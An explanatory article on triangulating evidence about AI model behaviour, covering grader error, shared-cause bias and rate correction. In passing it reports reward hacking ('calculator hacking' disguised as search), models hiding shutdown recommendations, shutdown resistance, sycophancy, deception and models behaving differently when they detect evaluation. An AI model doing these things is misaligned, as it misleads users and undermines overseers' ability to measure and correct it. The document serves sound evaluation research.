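# Checking findings about AI model behaviour across field data, experiments and published studies

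## What is being checked, and the three kinds of evidence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, behave in ways that their developers did not program and cannot find by reading the code. For example, some flatter their users, and some cheat on programming tasks. A behavioural finding is a claim about what a model does, how often, or under which conditions. The evidence comes from records of models in real use (field data), tests in which researchers choose the inputs and vary the conditions (laboratory experiments), and published studies. Researchers compare the three because each is prone to different errors, so an error in one may not appear in another. Social scientists, who have long faced the same problem when studying people, call this triangulation.

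One example is the claim that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, engages in "calculator hacking". OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) defines this as using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this use as a search. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what its designers wanted.

The first kind of evidence is field data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues ran a grader (another language model that reads and labels replies) over real ChatGPT conversations and found 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data, and left out Enterprise accounts, programmers' direct access and anything with a file attached, so the rate elsewhere could be different. A count like this also doesn't explain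 why the model does it.

The same team also estimated the rate in the laboratory. They took earlier conversations with GPT-5.2, removed the old reply, had GPT-5.4 write a new one and ran the same grader on the results. This gave 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, about 21 times too low. Because they controlled the set-up, they could look for the reason. They repeated the test on GPT-5.4's own later conversations, so that the users' requests matched real use exactly, and the largest errors mostly remained. The errors came mainly from the test environment, which did not reproduce the real product closely enough, and much less from changes in what people asked.

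Someone who knew only the published work would learn that calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, where it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour OpenAI tracked in this series, and that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. This history is useful, but it covers models in use between August 2025 and March 2026 and comes from the company that built them.

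### Four claims that sound alike

"GPT-5.4 does calculator hacking" can mean that the behaviour has occurred at least once, that the model is able to do it, that the model tends to do it without being told to, or that it happens in a certain share of real use. People frequently switch between these meanings, but evidence for one often does not support another.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour can occur, and it matters little how much effort it took to produce. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute built scenarios in which a model could act against its users' wishes, for example by hiding from a chief executive a message that recommended shutting the model down. Their first versions typically produced no cases, so they reworked the scenarios until some appeared. They consider this fair practice for demonstrating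 that a safeguard can fail, but a serious problem for any further conclusion about the model's nature. Researchers disagree about how much weight such demonstrations deserve without proper controls. A search that finds no cases is weak evidence that the behaviour cannot occur, because the next scenario might have produced it.

A claim about a model's ability, or capability, is a claim about what it would do under favourable conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) relays a philosophical definition in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A tester therefore has to get the model to try, by giving it clear instructions and whatever tools the task needs. Success is good evidence of the capability, but failure is harder to interpret because the model may have reached a limit on the length of its answer or misread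 the question.

Propensity is what a system tends to do, as Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put it, where capability is what it can do. The difference shows up in the mathematics. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model in educational testing, in which the chance of success rises with ability θ and falls with the difficulty b of the task:

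P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The number a sets how sharply the curve climbs. Extra ability never hurts. A tendency can hurt in either direction, so for propensities they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ stands for the strength of the tendency. Success is likely when θ lies between the limits l and u, and A scales the peak probability of success to 1. In the paper's example, a model can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The 50% gamble pays the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless model takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the $10, though both may be able to calculate the averages.

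A capability score is a poor guide to propensity. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), a simulation in which language models play criminals, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out individual steps almost equally well but differed widely in their propensity for "over-harm" (the paper's term). Someone who chose a model because it scored lower on dangerous skills would miss this difference.

A laboratory rate alone does not establish propensity either. A model that resists shutdown in one scenario may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may be so contrived that it could have pushed the model into almost anything. Järviniemi and colleagues try to tell these explanations apart by changing one feature at a time, such as whether the model faces replacement, and measuring how much the odds of misbehaviour change. (Going from 1% to 2% and from 33% to 50% both roughly double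 the odds, so they count as similar changes.) They varied 12 features across 11 environments and 23 models. Features that ought to matter to a scheming agent, such as threats and conflicting goals, explained the behaviour about as well as features with no strategic meaning, such as the wording of instructions or the date.

Prevalence depends on the users as well as the model. In symbols, with s running over the situations that come up in real use:

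prevalence = Σ (share of use in situation s) × (rate of the behaviour in s)

Laboratory experiments estimate the rate of a behaviour in situations that researchers picked, but not how often those situations arise in use. If a model misbehaves in half of all cases of a situation that arises in one message in 100,000, the prevalence is one in 200,000, which is about the rarest behaviour that OpenAI expects its replay method to measure. A 50% rate in an experiment and a near-zero rate in the logs can therefore both be correct. Prevalence can also rise without any change in the model if people start using it for something new.

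### From a word to a number

All four claims need a way of deciding what counts as a case. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) write the basic behavioural claim as follows: in setting S, according to evaluator E, behaviour B occurs at rate p. People usually quote the behaviour and the rate but forget the setting and the evaluator. The table lists terms for the parts of such a claim and the ways it can fail.

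| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The thing a study means to measure | Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear |
| Operationalisation | The concrete rule by which a study counts cases | Count a case whenever the model drops a correct answer because the user objects |
| Grader | The person or language model that labels outputs | A second model reads each reply and marks it "sycophantic" or "not sycophantic" |
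| Internal validity | The extent to which the change under study, and nothing else, produced the difference | It fails if the company quietly updates the model between the "before" and "after" tests |
| External validity | The extent to which a result holds outside the conditions that produced it | It fails if an effect found in GPT-4 disappears in Claude |
| Construct validity | The extent to which the count captures the construct | It fails if a test of "self-preservation" mostly picks up confusion about ambiguous shutdown instructions |

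These distinctions can affect results. Gupta and colleagues re-scored one fixed set of model outputs from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data makes a model misbehave broadly. The rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which grader they used and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. They also point to two tests of "situational awareness", one made of tasks on a Linux computer and the other largely of questions and answers. The two tests could give different results without contradicting each other.

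Even a careful written definition leaves room for disagreement. Romero and colleagues had one language model write test items, each aimed at a specified range of levels of a tendency. A second model then judged each item's range using a detailed rubric. It matched the specified range exactly for 30.5% of the items and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

The vocabulary of validity varies between fields. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, traces it to two traditions in psychology. In mental testing, construct validity is the whole argument for what a score means, while in the study of cause and effect it is one of several requirements, along with internal and external validity. Writers on AI benchmarks use the terms in their own way. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses internal validity to mean that a score tracks a capability, and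 external validity to mean that the capability carries over to deployment.

### What each source is good for

The great advantage of field data is that it can include situations nobody imagined beforehand. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. The company then paused access. Long records can also reveal habits that a single exchange would not. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a collection of 20 case reports on model behaviour, describes an agent called Hazel_OC that logged 312 instructions over 30 days, of which 76 were fairly ambiguous. It never asked for clarification, which would look like competence in any one conversation.

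But the agent reported this about itself, and Jeong could not tell how much a human had helped design the exercise. This is an extreme case of a common problem with field data. The users, their requests and the software around the model all vary at once, so the records rarely show what caused what. Outsiders usually cannot check these records either, because the conversations are private and stay with the company, as OpenAI acknowledges.

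Experiments are much better at identifying causes. Jeong had two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 play a repeated game in which each player either cooperates or betrays the other. With no special instructions, they cooperated in about 95% of rounds. When one copy was told to be aggressive and win, and the other to be careful and never lose, cooperation fell to about 20%. Only the instructions differed, so they are the obvious explanation, even with just ten matches in each condition. It is much less clear what this implies for an office assistant. In chess, where the model had many possible moves and plenty of prior knowledge, similar instructions had almost no effect.

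A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from real use, the model labelled almost all the material from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. Most benchmarks put a fixed set of questions to a model and leave out the people who would act on the answers. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) consider this omission perhaps the greatest weakness of the method.

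Published studies can reveal patterns that no single experiment would show. By reading across work on deception, sycophancy and resistance to shutdown, Gupta and colleagues found faults that recur from one topic to the next, including conclusions about emergent misalignment that rest on roughly 50 test questions. However, published results can be selective. Running a language model is cheap, and Lin warns of researchers who try dozens of prompts and settings and report only the combination that gave a significant result. Findings can also go out of date quickly. GPT-4 in September could answer the same prompt differently from GPT-4 in March, so a paper can be accurate about a model that no longer exists under the same name.

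### Where triangulation comes from

The word "triangulation" comes from surveying and navigation, where sightings from two known points fix the position of a third. Its use in checking measurements owes much to two American psychologists. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test is a "trait-method unit", meaning that its score reflects both the trait it is meant to measure and the method of measuring it. With one trait and one method, nobody can tell how much of the score comes from each. They therefore proposed measuring several traits by several methods and setting out all the correlations in a grid. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, and more closely than measures of different traits by the same method.

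Often they did not. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have captured mostly what children thought of one another in general. Similarly, if a grader marks down any reply with an irritating tone, its scores for "sycophancy" and "deception" could rise and fall together because of tone alone.

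Campbell and Fiske wanted the methods to be as different as possible, because methods that share a flaw can produce the same wrong answer, and they treated independence as a matter of degree. The sociologist Norman Denzin later widened the idea to four kinds of triangulation. Data triangulation compares different times, places or groups of people, such as logs from two products. Investigator triangulation brings in other researchers, who might rerun an experiment or label the same transcripts. Method triangulation compares results from different methods, such as an experiment and a study of conversation logs. Theory triangulation applies rival explanations to the same results. For example, a model that disables its own shutdown script may be protecting itself, or it may have read "finish the task" as the more important instruction.

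## When agreement between sources is evidence

Suppose that conversation logs, an experiment and a published study all report the same pattern, for example that a model flatters users who mention their credentials. This is strong evidence only if the three would rarely have agreed had the pattern not been real. Statisticians measure its strength with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(these reports if the pattern is real) / P(these reports if it is not)

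By Bayes' rule, the odds that the pattern is real after the reports are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. (The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false.)

### Three sources and one broken grader

Suppose the probability that a pattern is real starts at 0.2, so the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each source reports the pattern with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.2 if it is not, so one report has a likelihood ratio of 4. That raises the odds to 1 and the probability to 0.5. If all three sources report the pattern and are independent, their ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the odds to 16 and the probability to 16/17, or about 0.94.

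Sources are "independent" here if someone who already knew whether the pattern was real could not use one source's report to better predict another's.

Now let one language model grade the material from all three sources, and suppose there is a probability of 0.2 that this grader is broken and always answers yes. The chance of three positive reports is then:

if the pattern is real: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8³ = 0.6096

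if it is not: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.2064

The ratio falls from 64 to about 2.95, and the probability that the pattern is real falls from 0.94 to about 0.42. Most of the drop in probability occurs because the sources share a grader. If each source had its own grader, with an independent 0.2 chance of being broken, three positive reports would still raise the probability to 0.76.

More sources do not help for long, as the table shows.

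| Agreeing sources | Probability that the pattern is real, if the sources are independent | Likelihood ratio with the shared grader | Probability that the pattern is real, with the shared grader | Probability that the shared grader is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.33 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 3.07 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 2.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 2.31 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
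| 10 | above 0.999 | 1.43 | 0.26 | 0.92 |

The ratio peaks at two sources and then falls towards 1, where the reports provide no evidence and the probability is back at 0.2. This happens because imperfect sources using a working grader should occasionally report "no". Even if the pattern is real, ten such sources would all report it only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A broken grader produces ten positive reports every time, so unanimous agreement becomes evidence that the grader is broken.

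A single dissenting report can strengthen the case that a pattern is real. If nine sources report the pattern and one does not, the grader cannot be one that always answers yes. Each of the nine reports then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4, and the dissenting report divides it by 4. The result is 4⁹/4 = 65,536, so the pattern is almost certainly real.

Better sources would make unanimity less suspicious, but the possibility of a shared fault limits how much their agreement can show. If a shared fault would produce full agreement with probability f, then full agreement has at least that probability even when the pattern is not real, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/f. With f = 0.2 the limit is 5, and no number of sources could raise a 0.2 prior probability that the pattern is real above 0.56. Reducing f is usually more useful. Researchers can give the grader replies they know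 to be clean, and one "no" rules out a grader that always answers yes. Real faults are often narrower, such as a grader that fails only on long replies, so the clean replies need to resemble the material under study.

### Unreliable instruments

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, worked out a more general version of this problem. They start with a hypothesis of probability h and a consequence to test. The consequence holds with probability p if the hypothesis is true and with a lower probability q if it is false. The instrument is reliable with probability r, in which case it always reports correctly. Otherwise it gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the facts. After one positive report:

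P(hypothesis) = h(pr + a(1 − r)) / [(hp + (1 − h)q)r + a(1 − r)]

The report raises the probability from 1/2 to 5/8 when h, r and a are all 1/2, p is 3/4 and q is 1/4. The broken grader is a limiting case of the same model, with p = 0.8, q = 0.2, r = 0.8 and a = 1.

A second positive report can lower confidence in a hypothesis if both reports come from the same instrument testing different consequences of that hypothesis. For example, suppose the hypothesis has a 0.5 probability of being true and the instrument has a 0.5 probability of being reliable. An unreliable instrument gives a positive report with probability 0.9, and each consequence has a probability of 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. The first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.55, but the second lowers it to 0.52. The effect is most common when the instrument is probably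 unreliable, gives positive reports easily and tests consequences that are unlikely even if the hypothesis is true.

Independent instruments do not always provide stronger evidence. Bovens and Hartmann give a case in which two positive reports on one consequence of a hypothesis raise the hypothesis's probability to 0.80 if they come from a single instrument, but to 0.77 if they come from two. In this case, an unreliable instrument gives a positive report only 20% of the time, so two in a row from the same instrument are good evidence that it works.

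I would not carry this result over to language-model graders without care, because it depends on an unreliable instrument answering at random.

 

Claveau criticises this assumption in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. A grader that mistakes politeness for flattery will probably do so again when it rereads the same reply, so a second positive report adds very little. Claveau and Grenier later found further exceptions to the idea that more varied evidence gives more support, and concluded in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that the idea is at best a rule of thumb.

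### What has to differ

Sources that look very different can still go wrong together. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon argue that different materials, assumptions or theories do not guarantee the probabilistic independence that the calculation requires.

*Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena* (Kuorikoski and Marchionni, 2016) gives an account of when agreement between sources is evidence. It limits triangulation to inferring a phenomenon, meaning a repeatable effect, from data, and excludes inferring the theory that explains it. That inference depends on how each method produced its data and what could have gone wrong. Two methods support each other to the extent that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely, a condition the paper calls reliability independence.

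Whether two sources are independent depends on the claim as well as the methods. For example, fMRI scans track blood oxygen in the brain and MEG scans track electrical currents, so the two are fairly independent evidence that an area of the brain is active. They are much less independent as evidence of what the person is thinking, because both then rely on the same hypotheses about which area does what. Similarly, two experiments with different prompts may be independent evidence that a model changes its answers under pressure, but not that it does so to please the user, if that motive is an assumption in both.

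Repeating a test with one detail changed can rule out only the errors that come from that detail. If botanists see particles from several kinds of pollen jiggle in water, they can rule out a peculiarity of one kind as the cause, but not a life force in all pollen or something odd about the water. Rewording a prompt is a similarly limited check, but it is still useful because if the result disappears, the researchers know what made the difference.

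The philosopher Robert Hudson objects that a reliable method needs no confirmation from other methods, while several unreliable methods are no better than one. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that reliability comes in degrees. The arithmetic above supports them: one mediocre source raised the probability to 0.5, but three independent ones raised it to 0.94. Hudson is right about sources with a likelihood ratio of 1, since their combined ratio is 1 however many there are.

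*Evidential Variety and Mixed-Methods Research in Social Science* (Kuorikoski and Marchionni, 2023) uses a criminal trial to distinguish triangulation from two other uses of varied evidence. Two independent eyewitnesses who both saw the suspect provide triangulation. An expert who confirms that a witness had a clear view provides "security", because the expert's testimony supports the witness's reliability. A ballistics expert who testifies about the gun and a psychologist who testifies about the motive provide "integration", because they support different parts of one account. Researchers who check a grader against human labels are adding security. Those who take a behaviour's frequency from logs and its cause from an experiment are integrating, and should not count the two results as confirming each other.

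### Conflicting results and incompatible concepts

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, accepts that agreement among independent methods is valuable but thinks it is rare. Results may contradict each other, or differ so much in form that it is hard to tell whether they conflict. His example is influenza. Clinicians saw that outbreaks did not spread over long distances and concluded that the virus passes by close contact. Mathematical models and a case of infection aboard a grounded aircraft suggested that it could travel through the air. Stegenga argues that without a systematic way to weigh such evidence, appealing to varied methods is "worse than useless" because the variety caused the problem.

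He also points to a disputed case in which several ways of preparing samples for the electron microscope all showed a cell structure that biologists now regard as an artefact. This objection is weaker, because a method can be worth using even if it sometimes fails.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni concede much of the point about conflict. Evidence against a claim enters the calculation in the same way as evidence for it, with a ratio below 1, but the answer is only as good as the weights researchers give each source. Where they have no sound basis for any weights, they should suspend judgement. Stegenga has also compared combining evidence to combining votes, where Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, replies that the two problems differ in ways that make such a theorem irrelevant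 to evidence. That seems right, but researchers still need a sound basis for the weights.

The social scientist Norman Blaikie argued in 1991 that methods can also rest on incompatible assumptions about what they are studying. A survey researcher may treat honesty as a quantity to measure, while an interviewer may treat it as something whose meaning depends on the people involved. The same problem arises in AI research when one team counts a false statement as deception and another requires signs in the model's written reasoning that it meant to mislead. If both teams report "deception in 10% of cases", the matching numbers do not confirm either finding.

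Some social scientists respond by giving up the claim that agreement validates a measurement. *Triangulation and Integration* (Moran-Ellis, Alexander and colleagues, 2006) describes how they treat differing results as showing different sides of a complex phenomenon. This is reasonable for exploring a subject, but it makes claims harder to check, because disagreement can no longer show that a measurement was wrong.

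Kuorikoski and Marchionni prefer an empirical test. Two methods need not share a vocabulary if their results change together when researchers change the thing under study. Neuroscientists came to trust fMRI after they stimulated a macaque's brain directly and saw the effect in the images, although the theory of how the scans worked was still incomplete. Researchers could likewise instruct a model to mislead people and see whether both measures of deception rise.

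Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2023) hold that in the extreme case, where two methods really use incommensurable concepts, combining them would bring no benefit. *Triangulation, incommensurability, and conditionalization* uses a nonstandard Bayesian model to argue that it still could. For most studies of AI behaviour, the practical remedy is simply to compare the written definitions before comparing the rates.

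### Separating the behaviour from the method

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table that can expose a shared method even when nobody suspected one. In a hypothetical example, researchers measure both sycophancy and deception in 40 models, first by having a language model grade chat logs and then by using a scripted test scored by a fixed rule. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of scores across the models.

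| | Sycophancy, grader | Deception, grader | Sycophancy, test | Deception, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, grader | (0.90) | | | |
| Deception, grader | 0.75 | (0.88) | | |
| Sycophancy, test | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Deception, test | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.40 | (0.82) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well a measure agrees with itself when repeated. They are high, but a consistently wrong grader would also be reliable. The important numbers are 0.35 and 0.33, the correlations between two methods measuring the same behaviour. Campbell and Fiske require these to be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. They should also exceed the correlations between different behaviours, whether measured by different methods or the same one. They are barely higher than the different-method correlations (0.30 and 0.28) and lower than the same-method ones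 (0.75 and 0.40). Campbell and Fiske also require the behaviours to relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, which can only be tested with at least three behaviours.

The full table suggests that the grader responds mostly to something that affects both of its scores, and very little of the agreement between methods is specific to sycophancy. The 0.75 is therefore not good evidence that sycophantic models are also deceptive, and the 0.35 does not establish that two methods have confirmed the measure of sycophancy.

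In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same concept often correlated only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same task structure or scoring format, agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a measure of social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a new model.

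A weak correlation between benchmarks does not show which one is flawed, or that any is. The researchers had to group benchmarks under broad labels, and two tests of "bias" may use different definitions for good reasons. But if a model does well on three safety tests with the same label, the results do not necessarily confirm one another.

### Shared causes in AI research

Using one grader for every source has a real advantage when the aim is to compare rates. OpenAI applied the same grader to real and replayed conversations in its study of calculator hacking, so a difference between graders could not explain the 21-fold gap. If the two rates had matched, however, the match would have been poor evidence that the grader was identifying the behaviour correctly. The same problem can arise with two graders if researchers adjust the new one until it reproduces the old one's labels. (Changing the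 grader can alter the measured rate considerably, as the section on laboratory experiments explains.)

Using models from several companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Many language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and some learn from the outputs of other models, so they can make the same mistakes. Suppose that three graders each wrongly flag 20% of harmless replies. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly flag 0.8% of harmless replies. But if one harmless reply in ten misleads all three, and the rest of their errors are independent, the figure is about 10%, and taking a majority vote will not remove the shared errors.

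Two graders can agree often whether or not they tend to make the same mistakes. If each is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, they will still agree on 82% of cases, mostly because both are right. To detect shared errors, researchers need cases with trustworthy labels, where they can count how often both graders are wrong and compare that with the rate expected by chance. Human labels help, though a confident tone may mislead both people and models.

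One common precaution is to keep judge models from rating responses by their own provider's models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did this, so GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated Google's models and Gemini did not. This guards against bias towards a provider's own models, but not against errors that all the judges make. The study also recruited human raters, who are a better check on those shared errors.

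Papers can share a mistake even when they test different models. If an influential study counts a model as sycophantic whenever it abandons a correct answer after an objection, later studies may use the same rule to keep their results comparable. Ten of them could then agree that sycophancy is common, even though all ten count models that were merely unsure of the answer. Together they would be good evidence that models abandon correct answers, but almost no independent evidence that the cause is sycophancy. A study that varied who benefits from the changed answer would add more than an eleventh study using the same rule.

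The last shared cause is specific to systems that learn from text. When researchers publish a finding about one model, the paper and its news coverage enter the training data of the next. That model may then reproduce the behaviour partly because it has learned that AI systems behave this way. It might also recognise the published test and give the answer that the paper reported. The apparent replication then depends partly on the original result.

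A later model may have learned to resist shutdown from published accounts of an earlier model doing so. The new observation is still true, but it adds less support to the broader claim that such models develop the behaviour on their own, because the second result is not independent of the first. Publication can also make later results differ from the first, because developers read the same papers and may train their models to pass the published test. A grader may also have learned about a famous behaviour from the literature, and so be quick to see it in an ambiguous reply.

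A model whose training data ended before anyone described the behaviour cannot have learned it from the description, so older models are useful here even when they are otherwise obsolete. Researchers can also rewrite a published scenario with unfamiliar names, setting and wording, although a model may still recognise the plot. The most direct test is to compare two copies of a model trained on the same text, except that one copy's text excludes all discussion of the behaviour, including blog posts, news stories and fiction as well as papers.

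## Field data: how rates are measured and what distorts them

The reported rate of misbehaviour in real use can change even if the model's behaviour stays the same. The rate also depends on how people use the model, which conversations the company keeps, how accurately a grader flags misbehaviour, and which figures someone decides to publish.

### From a conversation to a published rate

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often conversations with Claude could disempower the user. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for replies that could leave users with false beliefs ("reality distortion"), users who leave moral judgements to the model, and users who let it make personal decisions or write personal messages for them. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each problem as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's delusion,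 for example, counts as severe reality distortion. The ratings measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

The sample was 1,499,397 random conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer product, between 12 and 19 December 2025. About 40% of them involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how much people use Claude for programming. It also combines results from several Claude models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling about 62% of conversations that week.

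Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look for changes over a year the team used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. Among these, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change of topic cannot be the whole explanation. But users choose what to rate, and those choices can change. Suppose they rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 50 disempowering ones and 500 in which Claude's code failed. If a better model prevents 400 of the failures and users no longer rate those conversations, the same 50 make up 8.3% of the total instead of 5%.

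The flagging had two stages. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that had little to do with the subject or in which the user had malicious aims, and Opus then rated the remaining 110,233. When the team tried the cheaper model on 5,000 of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. It discarded 78% of that sample overall, compared with 93% of the ordinary conversations, so the conversations that users rate are not typical.

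The published rate depends on which cases are counted. According to Anthropic, severe reality distortion occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, severe distortion of value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and severe distortion of actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The rate also depends on the unit. OpenAI reported calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, both in real use and in its forecasts before release, while Anthropic counted conversations. If a conversation has ten turns on average and no conversation contains more than one case, the rate per conversation is ten times the rate per turn.

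Some companies publish no absolute rate. Pinterest uses a language model to estimate every day what share of views go to posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail but gives mostly relative results, because the company treats the levels for sensitive policies as confidential.

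### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Two numbers describe how well a grader works. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of clean cases that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged rate combines real cases that the grader catches with clean ones that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

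Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model graders.

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99.7% specificity flags 0.5% of conversations. The true rate is then (0.005 + 0.997 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.997 − 1), or about 0.25%. The grader catches 80% of these cases, or about 0.2% of all conversations, so about 60% of its flags are false. Small changes in specificity change these results a lot, as the table shows for the same flagged rate and sensitivity.

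| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 0.50% | 20% |
| 99.8% | 0.38% | 40% |
| 99.7% | 0.25% | 60% |
| 99.6% | 0.13% | 80% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 100% |

At a specificity of 99.4% the formula gives a negative rate, which is a sign that at least one of the inputs is wrong.

Researchers usually estimate specificity by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels, and they need a great many labels for rare behaviours. If people check 1,000 clean conversations and find that the grader wrongly flagged three, the best estimate of specificity is 99.7%. But the 95% confidence interval for the share of clean conversations wrongly flagged runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%. The behaviour's true rate in the example could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 0.55%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly.

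When a behaviour is rare, false flags distort its measured rate much more than missed cases do. A grader that misses a tenth of real cases lowers the count by a tenth. But Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. So they write their grading instructions to keep false flags down, and when the rate suddenly rises, they first check whether the grader caused the increase.

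For common behaviours, the correction may hardly matter. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that a classifier flagged security flaws in 26.1% of "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. Correcting for the classifier's sensitivity of 82.5% and specificity of 94.2% gives a rate of 26.5%, because the missed cases and false flags almost cancel out. A classifier with the same error rates would be useless for a behaviour that occurs in 0.25% of conversations, since it would flag nearly 6% of the clean ones.

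The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes as often on the material under study as on the labelled examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines the use of one set of labels to correct the results for several models. Suppose two models each flatter users in 0.25% of conversations, but the newer one writes more warmly and the grader sometimes mistakes warmth for flattery. If specificity falls from 99.7% to 99.5% for the newer model, the grader will flag about 0.7% of its conversations. Applying the old correction gives 0.5%, so the newer model appears to flatter users twice as often as the older one.

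Nobody can apply the correction to Anthropic's rates with much confidence, because Sharma and colleagues do not report the grader's sensitivity or specificity for severe cases. They checked the grader, Opus, on 50 conversations that a person had also rated on seven scales. Opus chose the same level as the person for 74% of the 350 ratings and was within one level for 96%. This is reasonable agreement on a four-level scale, but it does not show how often Opus rates a harmless conversation as severe.

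That error rate could matter. Severe reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations means about 1,140 cases. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, almost the entire count. With a 1% error rate, a check on 50 clean conversations would find no errors about 60% of the time.

It is unlikely that nearly all the cases are false, because summaries of the severe ones describe recognisable problems, such as Claude emphatically confirming that a user is the target of organised surveillance. However, a language model wrote the summaries too, and no person read the original conversations in the main sample, to protect users' privacy. The summaries also revealed some mistakes. On a scale for users who treat the AI as an authority, Opus had flagged conversations in which users told the AI to call *them* "Master". The team warns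 against reading its results as precise estimates. Its confidence intervals cover only sampling error, which is small with 1.5 million conversations.

### When the grader finds nothing

Even a sample with no cases puts an upper limit on how common a behaviour is. If the behaviour's true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so researchers can take 3/n as an upper limit with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, if 100,000 conversations contain no cases, the rate is probably below 3 in 100,000.

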